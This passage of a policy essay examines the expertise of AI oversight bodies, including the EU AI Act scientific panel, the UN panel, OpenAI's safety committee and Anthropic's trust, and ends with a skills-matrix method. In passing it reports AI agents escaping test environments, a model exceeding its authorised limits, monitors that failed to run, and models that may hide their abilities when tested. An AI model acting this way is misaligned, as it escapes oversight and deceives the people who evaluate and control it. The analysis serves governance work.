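Requiring each expert to specialise in at least one area didn't ensure that every area had a specialist, as the group standard would. Sixty experts in model evaluation would all have qualified, leaving the other seven areas without a specialist. The European Commission had to prevent this when it chose among the applicants. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, requires the Commission to select with a view to multidisciplinary expertise but sets no minimum number of specialists per area.

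The European Commission states that the 60 members together have expertise in all eight areas. Its public list gives each member's name and nationality but not their area. An outsider would have to read the biographies published with the list, and decide in each case what counts as expertise, to find out how many members could judge an alert about cyber risk. An even split would give seven or eight members per area, or more if many members cover two.

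The areas also differ greatly in breadth. The area of misuse and deployment risks should be several areas, since it includes both biological weapons and discrimination. A panel could formally cover it with five virologists and have nobody who can tell whether a model treats women unfairly.

The call doesn't require members to have any minimum knowledge outside their specialty. The required research record probably ensures that most members understand AI models in general, which gives them more common ground than a virologist and a company lawyer would have. But an expert on computing power may still be unable to follow an argument about laboratory work.

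### Nationality and expertise

The Commission had to choose at least one and no more than three nationals from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. This rule applies only if the country has a qualified applicant and the panel can still achieve "sufficiently comprehensive coverage of relevant areas of expertise". On paper, expertise therefore comes before nationality. Gender matters only as a tie-breaker between equally qualified candidates, so it shouldn't reduce the panel's expertise.

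In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, criticised the national quotas before the Commission made its choice. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for expertise and to prefer specialists in advanced AI over the generalists who, in his view, had given earlier European expert groups mixed results.

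On the published list, 49 members are nationals of the 30 countries covered by the quota and 11 come from elsewhere, including Canada, China and the United States. Every EU country has at least one member, and of the 30 countries only Liechtenstein has none. Giving the other 29 countries one seat each took up 29 of the 60 seats, so the Commission had more freedom with the remaining 31. The list doesn't show whom the Commission turned down, so we can't tell from it whether the quota kept out better candidates.

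A national quota does less harm in a panel of 60 than it would on a board of seven. If the quota gives a seat to a weaker candidate, the board may lose its only specialist in an area. The larger panel probably has several other specialists who can do the work, though the weaker member still has a vote.

The quota is also a poor way to get a variety of professional backgrounds. Five members, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of a single research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. The five are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI* reports that only one of the three Italians on the panel lives and works in Italy. Five people out of 60 can't control a vote, but colleagues from one centre are more likely than strangers to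 miss the same problems, and that would matter more if two of them worked on the same three-person team.

Many of the best researchers have some link to industry, such as a grant or a contract to test models. Zenner thought this acceptable if enough other members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. The regulation is stricter about current jobs and contracts, barring every member from any that could affect their independence. Members disclose past jobs, research grants and investments in public declarations of interest.

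The stricter rule suits the panel because a small team does the work. If the three people who read the documents favour the developer, their 57 impartial colleagues offer little protection against that bias.

### Three people for a task

For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It consults the panel's chair and considers the members' expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns. When a national authority asks for help and the AI Office accepts the request, the Commission must appoint such a team.

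A panel of 60 can form 34,220 different teams of three, most of which would be wrong for any particular task. If eight members specialise in cyber risk, a team of three drawn at random would include at least one of them only 35% of the time. The panel's range of skills therefore helps only if whoever picks the team knows which skills the task needs and who has them.

It can be hard to judge at the start which expertise an alert needs. An alert about a model that finds and exploits software flaws obviously needs a specialist in cyber offence. It probably also needs someone who can tell whether the test results are reliable, someone who can estimate the damage, and someone who knows whether the provider's safeguards would hold. Those are four of the call's eight areas, so a team of three people with one area each could not cover them all. Members with expertise in two areas are therefore more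 useful to the panel, although it requires only "at least one".

A large pool helps because someone suitable is usually free. If each of eight cyber specialists is independently available for half of all tasks, at least one is available for 99.6% of them. With only two specialists, that falls to 75%. Recusal is also less disruptive, because the Commission can pass the task to another member with similar expertise.

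Qualified candidates whom the European Commission didn't appoint go on a reserve list for the two-year term. If the Commission dismisses a member, it can appoint a replacement from the list and must aim to preserve expertise, geographic representation and gender balance. Its regulation doesn't rank the three. Sixteen of the countries covered by the quota have exactly one national on the panel, so if one of those members leaves, the most skilled replacement may well be from another country, which would leave the departing member's country with no national on the panel.

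The reserve list is for replacing members, and the regulation doesn't provide for calling someone from it to join a team for one task. If no member has the right knowledge, the chair can ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders, provided at least three members request it. The hearing can supply facts, but its participants and conclusions become public, so it isn't a good place to discuss a provider's confidential test results.

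Because the Commission chooses the teams, it has some control over the advice it receives. The regulation offsets this by letting members prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time. They are not paid for this work, however, because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

### Twenty votes to ask, 31 to warn

A team that needs documents from a provider can't demand them itself. The rapporteur must first get permission from at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, and then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. A qualified alert requires "at least a simple majority of the members", which, read literally, means 31 of the 60 members, however many vote.

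Suppose the alert concerns cyber risk and all eight cyber specialists support it.

| Step | Votes needed | Votes needed from the other 52 | Share of the other 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | 20 | 12 | 23% |
| Qualified alert | 31 | 23 | 44% |

Even if all eight specialists voted for the alert, about three-quarters of the votes needed to issue it would have to come from members who specialise in something else. Those 52 members could also issue it against the advice of all eight, if 31 of them agreed.

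Because the threshold counts all members, not reading the team's report has the same effect as reading it and voting no. Suppose each of the 52 members has a 60% chance of reading the report and, if they read it, a 70% chance of supporting the alert. On average about 22 would vote for it, one fewer than necessary, and the alert would pass only about 42% of the time. If the chance of reading rose to 80%, it would pass about 97% of the time. These figures assume that members decide independently, but colleagues who talk to each other don't. Still, they suggest that an alert could fail because members were too busy to read the report, even when most of those who read it were convinced. A request for documents has a lower threshold and would pass more than 99% of the time even with a 60% chance of reading.

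The regulation requires the panel's voting rules to include a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who hadn't read the file would help to pass them.

Most voters also can't check the evidence, because only the rapporteur and the contributors may see what the provider hands over, and only for a limited time. At least 28 of the 31 people who vote for an alert must therefore rely on what three colleagues tell them. This protects the provider's secrets, but it means most of the panel can only question the team's account.

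An alert only starts an inquiry. The AI Office has to evaluate it, normally within two weeks, and can close it if the panel was wrong, so a false alarm raised by non-specialist voters does less harm than a mistaken vote on whether to release a model. This check doesn't help when the cyber specialists see a real danger that the other members fail to recognise, because the AI Office then receives no alert to evaluate.

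The threshold is higher for alerts because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider. The panel could still make better use of its specialists without changing it. The regulation allows the panel to add more specific procedures for alerts, so it could record how members with expertise in the subject voted and why. The AI Office would then know whether an alert that passed with 31 votes had the support of eight cyber specialists or none.

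### Where law, ethics and fundamental rights sit

None of the eight areas is law, ethics or governance. Fundamental rights appear in two of them, as a type of model evaluation in one and as one of many misuse and deployment risks in the other. Internal audits and incident response, which are governance skills, come under technical mitigation. The regulation's selection criteria mention expertise in "applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality", but the matching sentence in the call omits those words.

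The panel includes lawyers and ethicists anyway. Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard are law professors, and Judith Simon works on the ethics of information technology. But the rules don't guarantee that their successors will have similar backgrounds, so a future panel could cover all eight areas without a lawyer.

The EU has other bodies for these subjects. The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel, with members from academia, civil society and industry. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have a permanent role in it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs. One is a lawyer who works on fundamental rights at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, and the other is an executive at a Portuguese analytics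 company.

Ethics advice comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. In November 2026, the group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They made a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, recommending stronger testing and human oversight for AI uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, while allowing lower-risk uses to move faster.

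Dividing skills between bodies makes some sense. The Forum includes companies with a commercial interest in the rules, and it would be wrong to give them a vote on whether a competitor's model is dangerous. The Scientific Panel can stick to questions of fact and leave others to balance competing interests.

But separate bodies have more trouble sharing what they know. Groups often fail to use a fact that only one member holds, even when everyone is in the same room. Here the rights specialists may be working elsewhere and barred from seeing the provider's documents. Suppose a model used to rank job applicants gives lower scores to people with foreign names. An evaluator on a three-person team can measure the difference, but may not know whether it breaks the law or whom it harms most. The Forum has people who do know, but they have no vote on an alert and can't see the evidence for it.

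The two bodies do have some contact. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the chair and vice-chair of the Scientific Panel explained their work at the Forum's November meeting and discussed how it could fit with the Forum's. For an alert that concerns fundamental rights, putting one of the panel's own lawyers on the team of three would be more reliable than relying on this contact.

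### The panel's first case: loss of control

The panel held a special session on 9 October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. It discussed loss-of-control incidents, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety and security practices.

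These questions take more than one kind of skill. An engineer can help define a breach of containment so that a company can't leave out the awkward cases. Whether a company has really changed its practices is a governance question, and judging that takes someone who can tell a new policy from a working control, as the case of OpenAI's monitors showed.

The episode also shows that the panel can influence enforcement without a formal vote. The AI Office made the requests, so the panel presumably didn't need the support of 20 members to suggest questions. Knowing what to ask may be more useful in practice than the power to issue a warning, as with the data requests of OpenAI's safety committee.

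The panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed its initial work under five headings: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Three of the five come from the call's area of misuse and deployment risks, which covered too much. The panel has therefore begun to divide that area into parts that different specialists can handle, and this division is a better basis for choosing teams than the call's own list. Law and ethics still have no heading of their own, although socio-technical risks could include some of both.

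### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appoints its 40 members for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The selection criteria are expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, with attention to developing countries. They don't list specific areas of expertise like the eight in the EU's call.

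Under the UN rule, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The limit on affiliations is a good idea that the EU's rules lack. Three of the EU panel's members still belong to the Cambridge centre, one more than the UN limit would allow.

In September 2026 the UN panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel defines loss of control as when humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The panel warns that the end of the attack doesn't guarantee that people can keep such agents under control. Qinghua Lu, a member who specialises in AI engineering and safety, called for protections that cover both a model and the system around it.

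Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning researcher who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU panel. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* quotes him as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. If the EU panel reaches the same view, its agreement will be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement from a body that shares no members with the UN panel.

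The UN panel can probably manage with a looser rule on skills because it publishes its reasoning. If it has no expert on labour markets, economists can read its report and point out what is missing. The EU panel's alerts may rest on documents that only three people have seen, so outsiders are much less likely to notice that the team lacked a skill.

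## Boards, committees and trusts at AI companies

For a question about cyber risk, the EU can choose three suitable people from a panel of 60. The oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have two to five members each, and the same people deal with every question. So each member has to cover several skill areas, and one departure can leave an area without anyone who knows it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

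OpenAI's board formed this committee in May 2024 and put four directors in charge of it: Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five of OpenAI's staff experts also sat on it, including AI researchers John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki. None of the four directors was a machine-learning researcher, so they depended on employees for technical judgment. Altman was also helping to oversee his own decisions. In June OpenAI added a security specialist, the retired general Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency. In August it added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that by mid-September the committee consisted of four directors, with Kolter as chair, and no longer included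 Taylor or Altman.

Kolter brought the skill the first four directors most obviously lacked. According to OpenAI (2024), his research covers AI safety, alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and automated tests of how robust a model is. He was probably the only specialist in model evaluation among the four directors of September 2024.

He now has a colleague with the same skill, Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's company, has appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He has also evaluated frontier models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including their capabilities that matter for national security. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025),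 so it has five if nobody has left since.

The committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and can halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation explains why it chose Christiano but does not list the skills that the committee as a whole must have. Such a list would have to be long, because Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with the whole range of safety and security issues, not only threats to humanity's existence. Fortune's examples of these issues are a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, which takes a biologist or a chemist to judge, and a chatbot that damages people's mental health, which takes a psychologist or a psychiatrist. None of the five members has a documented background in any of these fields.

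Christiano's appointment therefore strengthened the area in which the committee was already strongest. Suppose each member is unavailable for 10% of decisions, through absence or recusal, independently of the others. With Kolter alone, the committee would have had no evaluation specialist for 10% of decisions. With two it has none for only 1%. Computer security and law still depend on Nakasone and Seligman, so each remains a single-holder area, one with exactly one specialist. The chance that at least one of these three areas has nobody falls from 27% to 20%:

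$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27, \qquad 1 - 0.99 \times 0.9^2 = 0.20.$$

A second lawyer or a second security specialist would have reduced it just as much. A biosecurity specialist would have covered an area in which the committee may have nobody.

The committee still has good reasons to want a second evaluation specialist. Members will argue about evaluation results more than any other evidence, and Kolter's colleagues could hardly have corrected him if he misread a test. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen the committee's work. The OpenAI Foundation also describes Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, which is valuable on a body that may have to refuse a release.

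The appointment also limits what Christiano can do for the government, however. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses his help with work he is unusually well qualified to do. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Two competing developers and the government have all turned to him, so there are probably very few people with his qualifications.

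### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is further from day-to-day safety decisions than OpenAI's committee. Its main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though it can replace directors who refuse to do so. The trustees also advise the board and management on decisions about AI's risks. Anthropic expects them to focus on long-term issues, such as whether executives have an incentive to test future models carefully, and to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy.

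Anthropic has published clearer selection criteria than OpenAI. The Trust is supposed to have five members with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise (organisations with a social purpose). Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. The four fields are a standard for the group, while the understanding of AI resembles a minimum for each member, so together they come close to a mixed standard. The trustees have since chosen their own successors in consultation with the company. The Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO* lists the same four fields from the company's 2026 IPO prospectus.

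The Trust had four members after its latest appointment, in October 2026, and one vacancy, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

- **Neil Buddy Shah**, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and works in global health.
- **Richard Fontaine** runs a national security think tank. Anthropic also lists posts at the National Security Council and the State Department.
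- **Ben Bernanke** chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks. Anthropic expects him to contribute to its research on how AI changes the economy.
- **Christopher Stubbs** is an experimental physicist and a former dean of science at Harvard.

None of the four has a documented career in AI safety, the first field on Anthropic's list. Christiano covered that field in 2023. Stubbs may now come closest. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Someone who has spent decades separating faint signals from noise could probably learn to judge model evaluations faster than a diplomat could. But detecting a model that hides its abilities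 is different from detecting a distant supernova, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, given the trustees' documented careers. A defender could answer that choosing directors is governance work, for which a former central banker is well suited. But trustees who can't judge technical skill will have trouble telling which board candidates have it, and Anthropic itself put AI safety on the list.

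A small body can quickly lose its expertise in an area such as law. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the Trust, citing his experience in law and governance. Anthropic later announced that he had left within the year to become its head of global affairs. The Trust then had no member with a documented legal career. Even a third of the seats on paper would not have prevented this loss, because one member held all of the Trust's legal knowledge. His move also raises a question about independence, since trustees who can later take a job at the company may hesitate to anger its managers, although nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's work.

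Legal knowledge matters to the Trust because Anthropic's directors work under an unusual rule. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue investors' financial interests together with the company's public mission, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, so a lawyer who moved from one company to the other would have to learn a different test.

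The trustees' skills also matter only to the extent that the trustees have power. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it allowed large enough majorities of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. thezvi reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. A better mix of trustees would improve the Trust's advice but could not stop such an override.

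### The committee on Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, the closest equivalent to OpenAI's committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing. Narasimhan is a physician-scientist who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic highlights his experience bringing more than 35 new medicines through development and approval. Liddell is a former White House official whose career Anthropic describes as combining technology, public service and governance.

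Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies also test products whose dangers they don't fully know, show the results to sceptical regulators and have to stop if the results are bad enough. But a drug can't try to evade its tests, as an AI model might, and neither member has a documented background in testing models or defending computer networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher and also sits on the board. Under the EU's bank rules, his knowledge wouldn't count towards filling that gap, because he is an executive.

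This table sets the documented careers on all three bodies against the four families of skill, with the technical family split into three areas.

| Area | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | Anthropic's board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Kolter, Christiano | None documented | None documented |
| Computer security | Nakasone | None documented | None documented |
| Biology and medicine | None documented | Shah (global health) | Narasimhan |
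| Law | Seligman | None documented | None documented |
| Ethics | None documented | None documented | None documented |
| Governance | D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah, Stubbs | Liddell, Narasimhan |

Where the table lists "None documented", someone may still have the skill, because a public biography is a few paragraphs long and leaves out courses, private study and most of what a person did in each job. Fontaine may know a great deal about cyberattacks, and any of these people may have read more moral philosophy than their biographies show. The table could also overstate some members' skills. Narasimhan and Shah know medicine, but that doesn't make either of them a specialist in biological weapons.

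The governance row is the fullest because companies like to appoint people who have led large organisations. Most of these leaders received reports from auditors and risk managers rather than doing that work themselves. A former chief executive probably knows how bad news fails to reach the top, but may not know how to check that a control was carried out. Ethics is the emptiest row, which matters more because the whole body, not only its specialists, decides how much risk to accept. The more serious problem is that nobody on these bodies has the job of speaking for the people a model might harm.

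### What is known about their part in the decisions of 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's safety committee had the power to stop the release, but OpenAI's published accounts of the committee's powers and members don't show whether it used that power, approved a proposal from management or heard about the decision afterwards. The clearest evidence that the committee acts is still its chair's testimony that it had twice formally asked for a delay.

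If Kolter or another member found a problem that staff had missed, the case would be strong evidence for having a specialist on the committee. If managers had already decided to stop, a committee with no technical knowledge could have agreed just as easily. OpenAI's own tests found the reported problem, so the shelving is little evidence of how well the committee would do when staff believe a model is safe.

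The Trust's influence is also hard to trace. Anthropic announces whom the trustees appoint but describes the trustees' advice on AI's risks only in general terms, so outsiders can judge the Trust's choice of directors but can't tell whether it ever changed a decision about a model. A company could make both kinds of body easier to assess, without revealing secrets, by publishing for each major release whether the body gave its view, what extra evidence it asked for and which members recused themselves.

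### Do company boards need an AI expert?

Most companies use AI rather than develop it, and their boards face a simpler version of the same question. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which advises companies, give reasons against reserving a seat for an AI expert. They write that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to be a good director of a public company. Those who do may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or business with suppliers. Appointing an AI expert could also prompt investors to ask why the board has no expert in cybersecurity or political risk.

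The most interesting objection to appointing an AI expert to a board is that the other directors may defer too much to the expert and lose their reason to learn about AI themselves. Research on groups gives some support to the worry about deference. A board could therefore debate less after appointing an expert than it did before.

Gesser and colleagues think that directors can rely on managers and outside advisers instead. Section 141(e) of the corporation law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets directors rely in good faith on reports from company officers, or from experts chosen with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within those people's competence. If a report turns out to be wrong, directors who relied on it in this way have a defence against a claim that they were careless.

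Relying on others under section 141(e) helps protect directors from losing a lawsuit. It is much less help in ensuring that the board notices a dangerous model, because the section protects the directors, not the people the model might harm. Directors also need some knowledge to rely on others sensibly. A director who knows little about AI may believe that the chief technology officer is competent to interpret a virology test, when the officer knows no more about viruses than the board does.

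The case for including an expert is that a board without one can't challenge management. Its directors will usually defer to the managers they are supposed to oversee. If one director is an expert, the others can defer to someone who at least doesn't work for those managers.

To see when an expert is worth having on the board, suppose management's reports miss a serious flaw in 20 of every 100 releases, and the directors, none of them experts, find five of those flaws by asking questions. An expert who joined them would find 12.

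| Situation | Flaws found out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No expert; the directors ask questions | 5 |
| Independent expert; the others keep asking | 14 |
| Independent expert; the others stop asking | 12 |
| Expert with business ties who reports a third of what they find; the others stop asking | 4 |

The second row assumes that the other directors find a quarter of the eight flaws the expert misses. On these figures, deference alone makes the board miss two more flaws, but it still does far better than it would without the expert. It does worse than it would without the expert only if the expert also has a conflict of interest. So a board that can find only a conflicted expert may do better to leave the seat empty and hire an independent adviser. Fear of deference shouldn't stop a board from appointing an independent expert.

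The two sides also agree on much. Gesser and colleagues want every director to have at least a basic knowledge of AI, and they don't want to discourage boards from appointing a well-qualified expert. They say that AI is fundamental enough to require one at only a very small percentage of companies. Frontier model developers are clearly among them. It is harder for these developers to decide which experts they need, since an "AI expert" could be an evaluator, a security engineer or a specialist in AI law, and none of these can do the others' work.

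### Who should sit on an ethics board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest considering expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception when choosing members of an AI ethics board. They expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise, although the right mix depends on what the board does. Their list omits governance expertise. This fits their view that most members will be unable to review a company's risk management, but it means someone else has to do that review. OpenAI's failure to run its monitors during the cyber evaluations suggests that a board with real power should be able to review risk management itself.

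Seniority helps because managers listen to senior people and give them information more readily. An advisory board needs senior members more than a board with binding powers does, because it can rely only on its members' influence. But senior people are harder to recruit and have less time, and junior people often do the actual work. A body could appoint both, for example a retired regulator whom executives can't easily ignore and a younger researcher who has built evaluations in the past year. The younger member may well be the stronger specialist, because the field changes so fast.

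A table of skills is more likely to miss public perception than any other criterion. Schuett and colleagues warn that a highly controversial member can drive others away and damage the board's credibility. They cite Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as a board that failed in this way.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an advisory council of eight outside members to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included researchers in AI and mathematics, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, a former senior diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Few company bodies since have covered as many fields. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender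 rights and immigration. Acquisti withdrew within days, and on 4 April Google closed the council, which had given no advice.

The protesters objected that one of the people advising on fairness had, in their view, opposed fair treatment for some of the groups concerned. Nobody had argued that the council lacked a skill. In the terms used earlier for group tasks, a body's expertise depends mostly on its best member, while its legitimacy depends partly on its least accepted one. One excellent virologist can give a body competence in virology, but seven trusted members can't make up for an eighth whom many of the affected people reject.

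A company need not choose only people to whom nobody objects. Many conservatives would have distrusted a council without a conservative, and a member with no known opinions may not have thought much about the subject. Google probably erred in its procedure as well as its choice of members. It picked all eight itself and announced them together, so employees and the public could only protest afterwards. If it had published its criteria and invited comments on a list of candidates, the same dispute might have taken place before the council's reputation depended on it. The selection of trustees at Anthropic has a similar weakness, since the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and nobody outside has a formal role.

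### What the White House accord asks of board committees

The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 has one sentence on board committees, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full. Each company will designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the teams that operate its safety controls. The committee will receive reports from those teams and from internal and external auditors and evaluators, and it must ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

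The sentence sets no skill requirement for individual members or for the committee as a whole. It requires only independence, which it doesn't define. A committee of three retired bankers with no ties to the company could therefore qualify.

Yet the last duty takes considerable skill. Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a monitor doesn't run in some test environments, and a month later management says it has fixed the problem. A committee that only records that answer hasn't made sure the monitor works. Someone has to ask whether engineers have set off a false alarm to see if the monitor catches it, and who would notice if it stopped running again. The first question takes some technical knowledge, and the second takes governance skill. If Anthropic used its existing safety and risk committee for this work, Narasimhan and Liddell would need to have both between them.

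The committee will also have to judge the evaluators' methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. Two companies may therefore receive equally favourable reports after very different tests. A committee member who can't tell an easy test from a hard one won't know whether a favourable report means the model is safe.

The companies have promised to meet and establish standards and best practices, and they could use that work to add what the accord leaves out. They could borrow the disclose-or-explain approach of the American rule on financial experts in audit committees. A safety committee would need experts of more than one kind, so a comparable rule could have each company name the members who can judge model evaluations, computer security and biological risks, and explain why it names no one for any of these areas.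 The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. If legislators copied the sentence on board committees as it stands, they would require independence by law but still leave competence to each company.

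## How to map a panel's skills and find the gaps

The White House accord leaves each company to decide which skills its safety committee needs. An oversight body can work this out with a skills matrix, a table with members as rows, skill areas as columns and a rated level in each cell. European banks have a ready-made matrix, but its columns describe banking. A body that oversees AI has to build its own, in seven steps:

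1. List the decisions due in the next year.
2. Derive skill areas from the questions those decisions raise.
3. Define each level by what a person at that level can do.
4. Set the floor and the number of specialists for each area.
5. Rate every member on evidence.
6. Mark the gaps and the single-holder areas.
7. Test the result on a past incident.

Ratings come late because a body that starts with its current members will tend to list the subjects they already know.

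### From decisions to skill areas

| Decision | Questions it raises | Skill areas |
|---|---|---|
| May a test of dangerous abilities begin? | Could the model get out of the test environment? Who is watching, and who can stop it? | Computer security, loss of control, audit and risk, governance |
| May the model go out? | What can it do, will the safeguards hold, is the release lawful, and who bears the remaining risk? | All eight areas listed below |
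| Has management fixed a fault? | Has the control run since the repair, and who will check it next year? | Computer security, audit and risk, governance |
| What should follow an incident? | What happened, who must hear about it, and what has to change? | Depends on the incident |

The first decision is easy to forget, and a body that lists only release decisions may never look for someone who can judge whether a test environment will contain the AI being tested.

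Suppose a panel of seven reviews its decisions and identifies eight areas of skill they require: (1) model evaluation, (2) computer security, (3) biological and chemical misuse, (4) loss of control, (5) law, (6) audit and risk, (7) ethics and affected groups, and (8) governance. Audit and governance are separate because someone who can tell whether a control ran may not know who in the company had authority to act on the result.

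### Levels, the floor and the number of specialists

A skill described as a task is easier to check than one described as "good knowledge of security", which could apply to almost anyone who works with computers. The panel uses the 0-to-3 scale introduced earlier, with level 2 as the minimum and level 3 for specialists.

| Level | Computer security | Audit and risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Can't say what an isolated test environment is for | Can't tell a written policy from a working control |
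| 1 | Can explain the basic terms | Can explain the basic terms |
| 2 | After hearing how agents got out, can ask what else the same flaw would allow | After reading an audit report, can ask how the auditor knows that the control ran |
| 3 | Can find the way out from the logs and the network plan, without help | Can establish from the records whether the control ran on a given day |

The number of specialists depends on how often they will be unavailable. If each specialist in an area misses a share $u$ of decisions, independently of the others, then all $k$ of them miss the same decision with probability $u^k$. To keep this probability at or below $\varepsilon$, the panel needs

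$$k \ge \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln u}.$$

Two specialists in an area, the number OpenAI's committee has for evaluation, are enough if each misses 10% of decisions and the panel accepts having no specialist for 1% of them. If conflicts of interest raise the share each specialist misses to 20%, the panel needs three. The panel decides on two specialists in every area.

### Seven members and eight areas

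Members A to G then receive these ratings. The numbers at the top are the areas.

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3** | 2 | 1 | **3** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | **3** | **3** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | **3** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 | **3** |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 | **3** |
| F | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 | **3** | 2 |
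| G | 2 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 |
| *Specialists* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *Members below the floor* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The panel meets the group standard, since every area has a specialist. But B is the only specialist in computer security, C in biological and chemical misuse, and F in ethics. These three areas are gaps, because the panel wanted two specialists in each.

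The last two rows are most useful when read together. Biological and chemical misuse has one specialist, C, and three members who couldn't follow C's explanation, so only D, F and G could notice if C made a mistake. Ethics also has one specialist, but only B is below the floor.

Suppose B once tested the developer's security and has to stand aside from a decision about it. The panel then has no security specialist, and A becomes its only specialist in model evaluation. A, D, E and G still know enough about security to question an outside expert.

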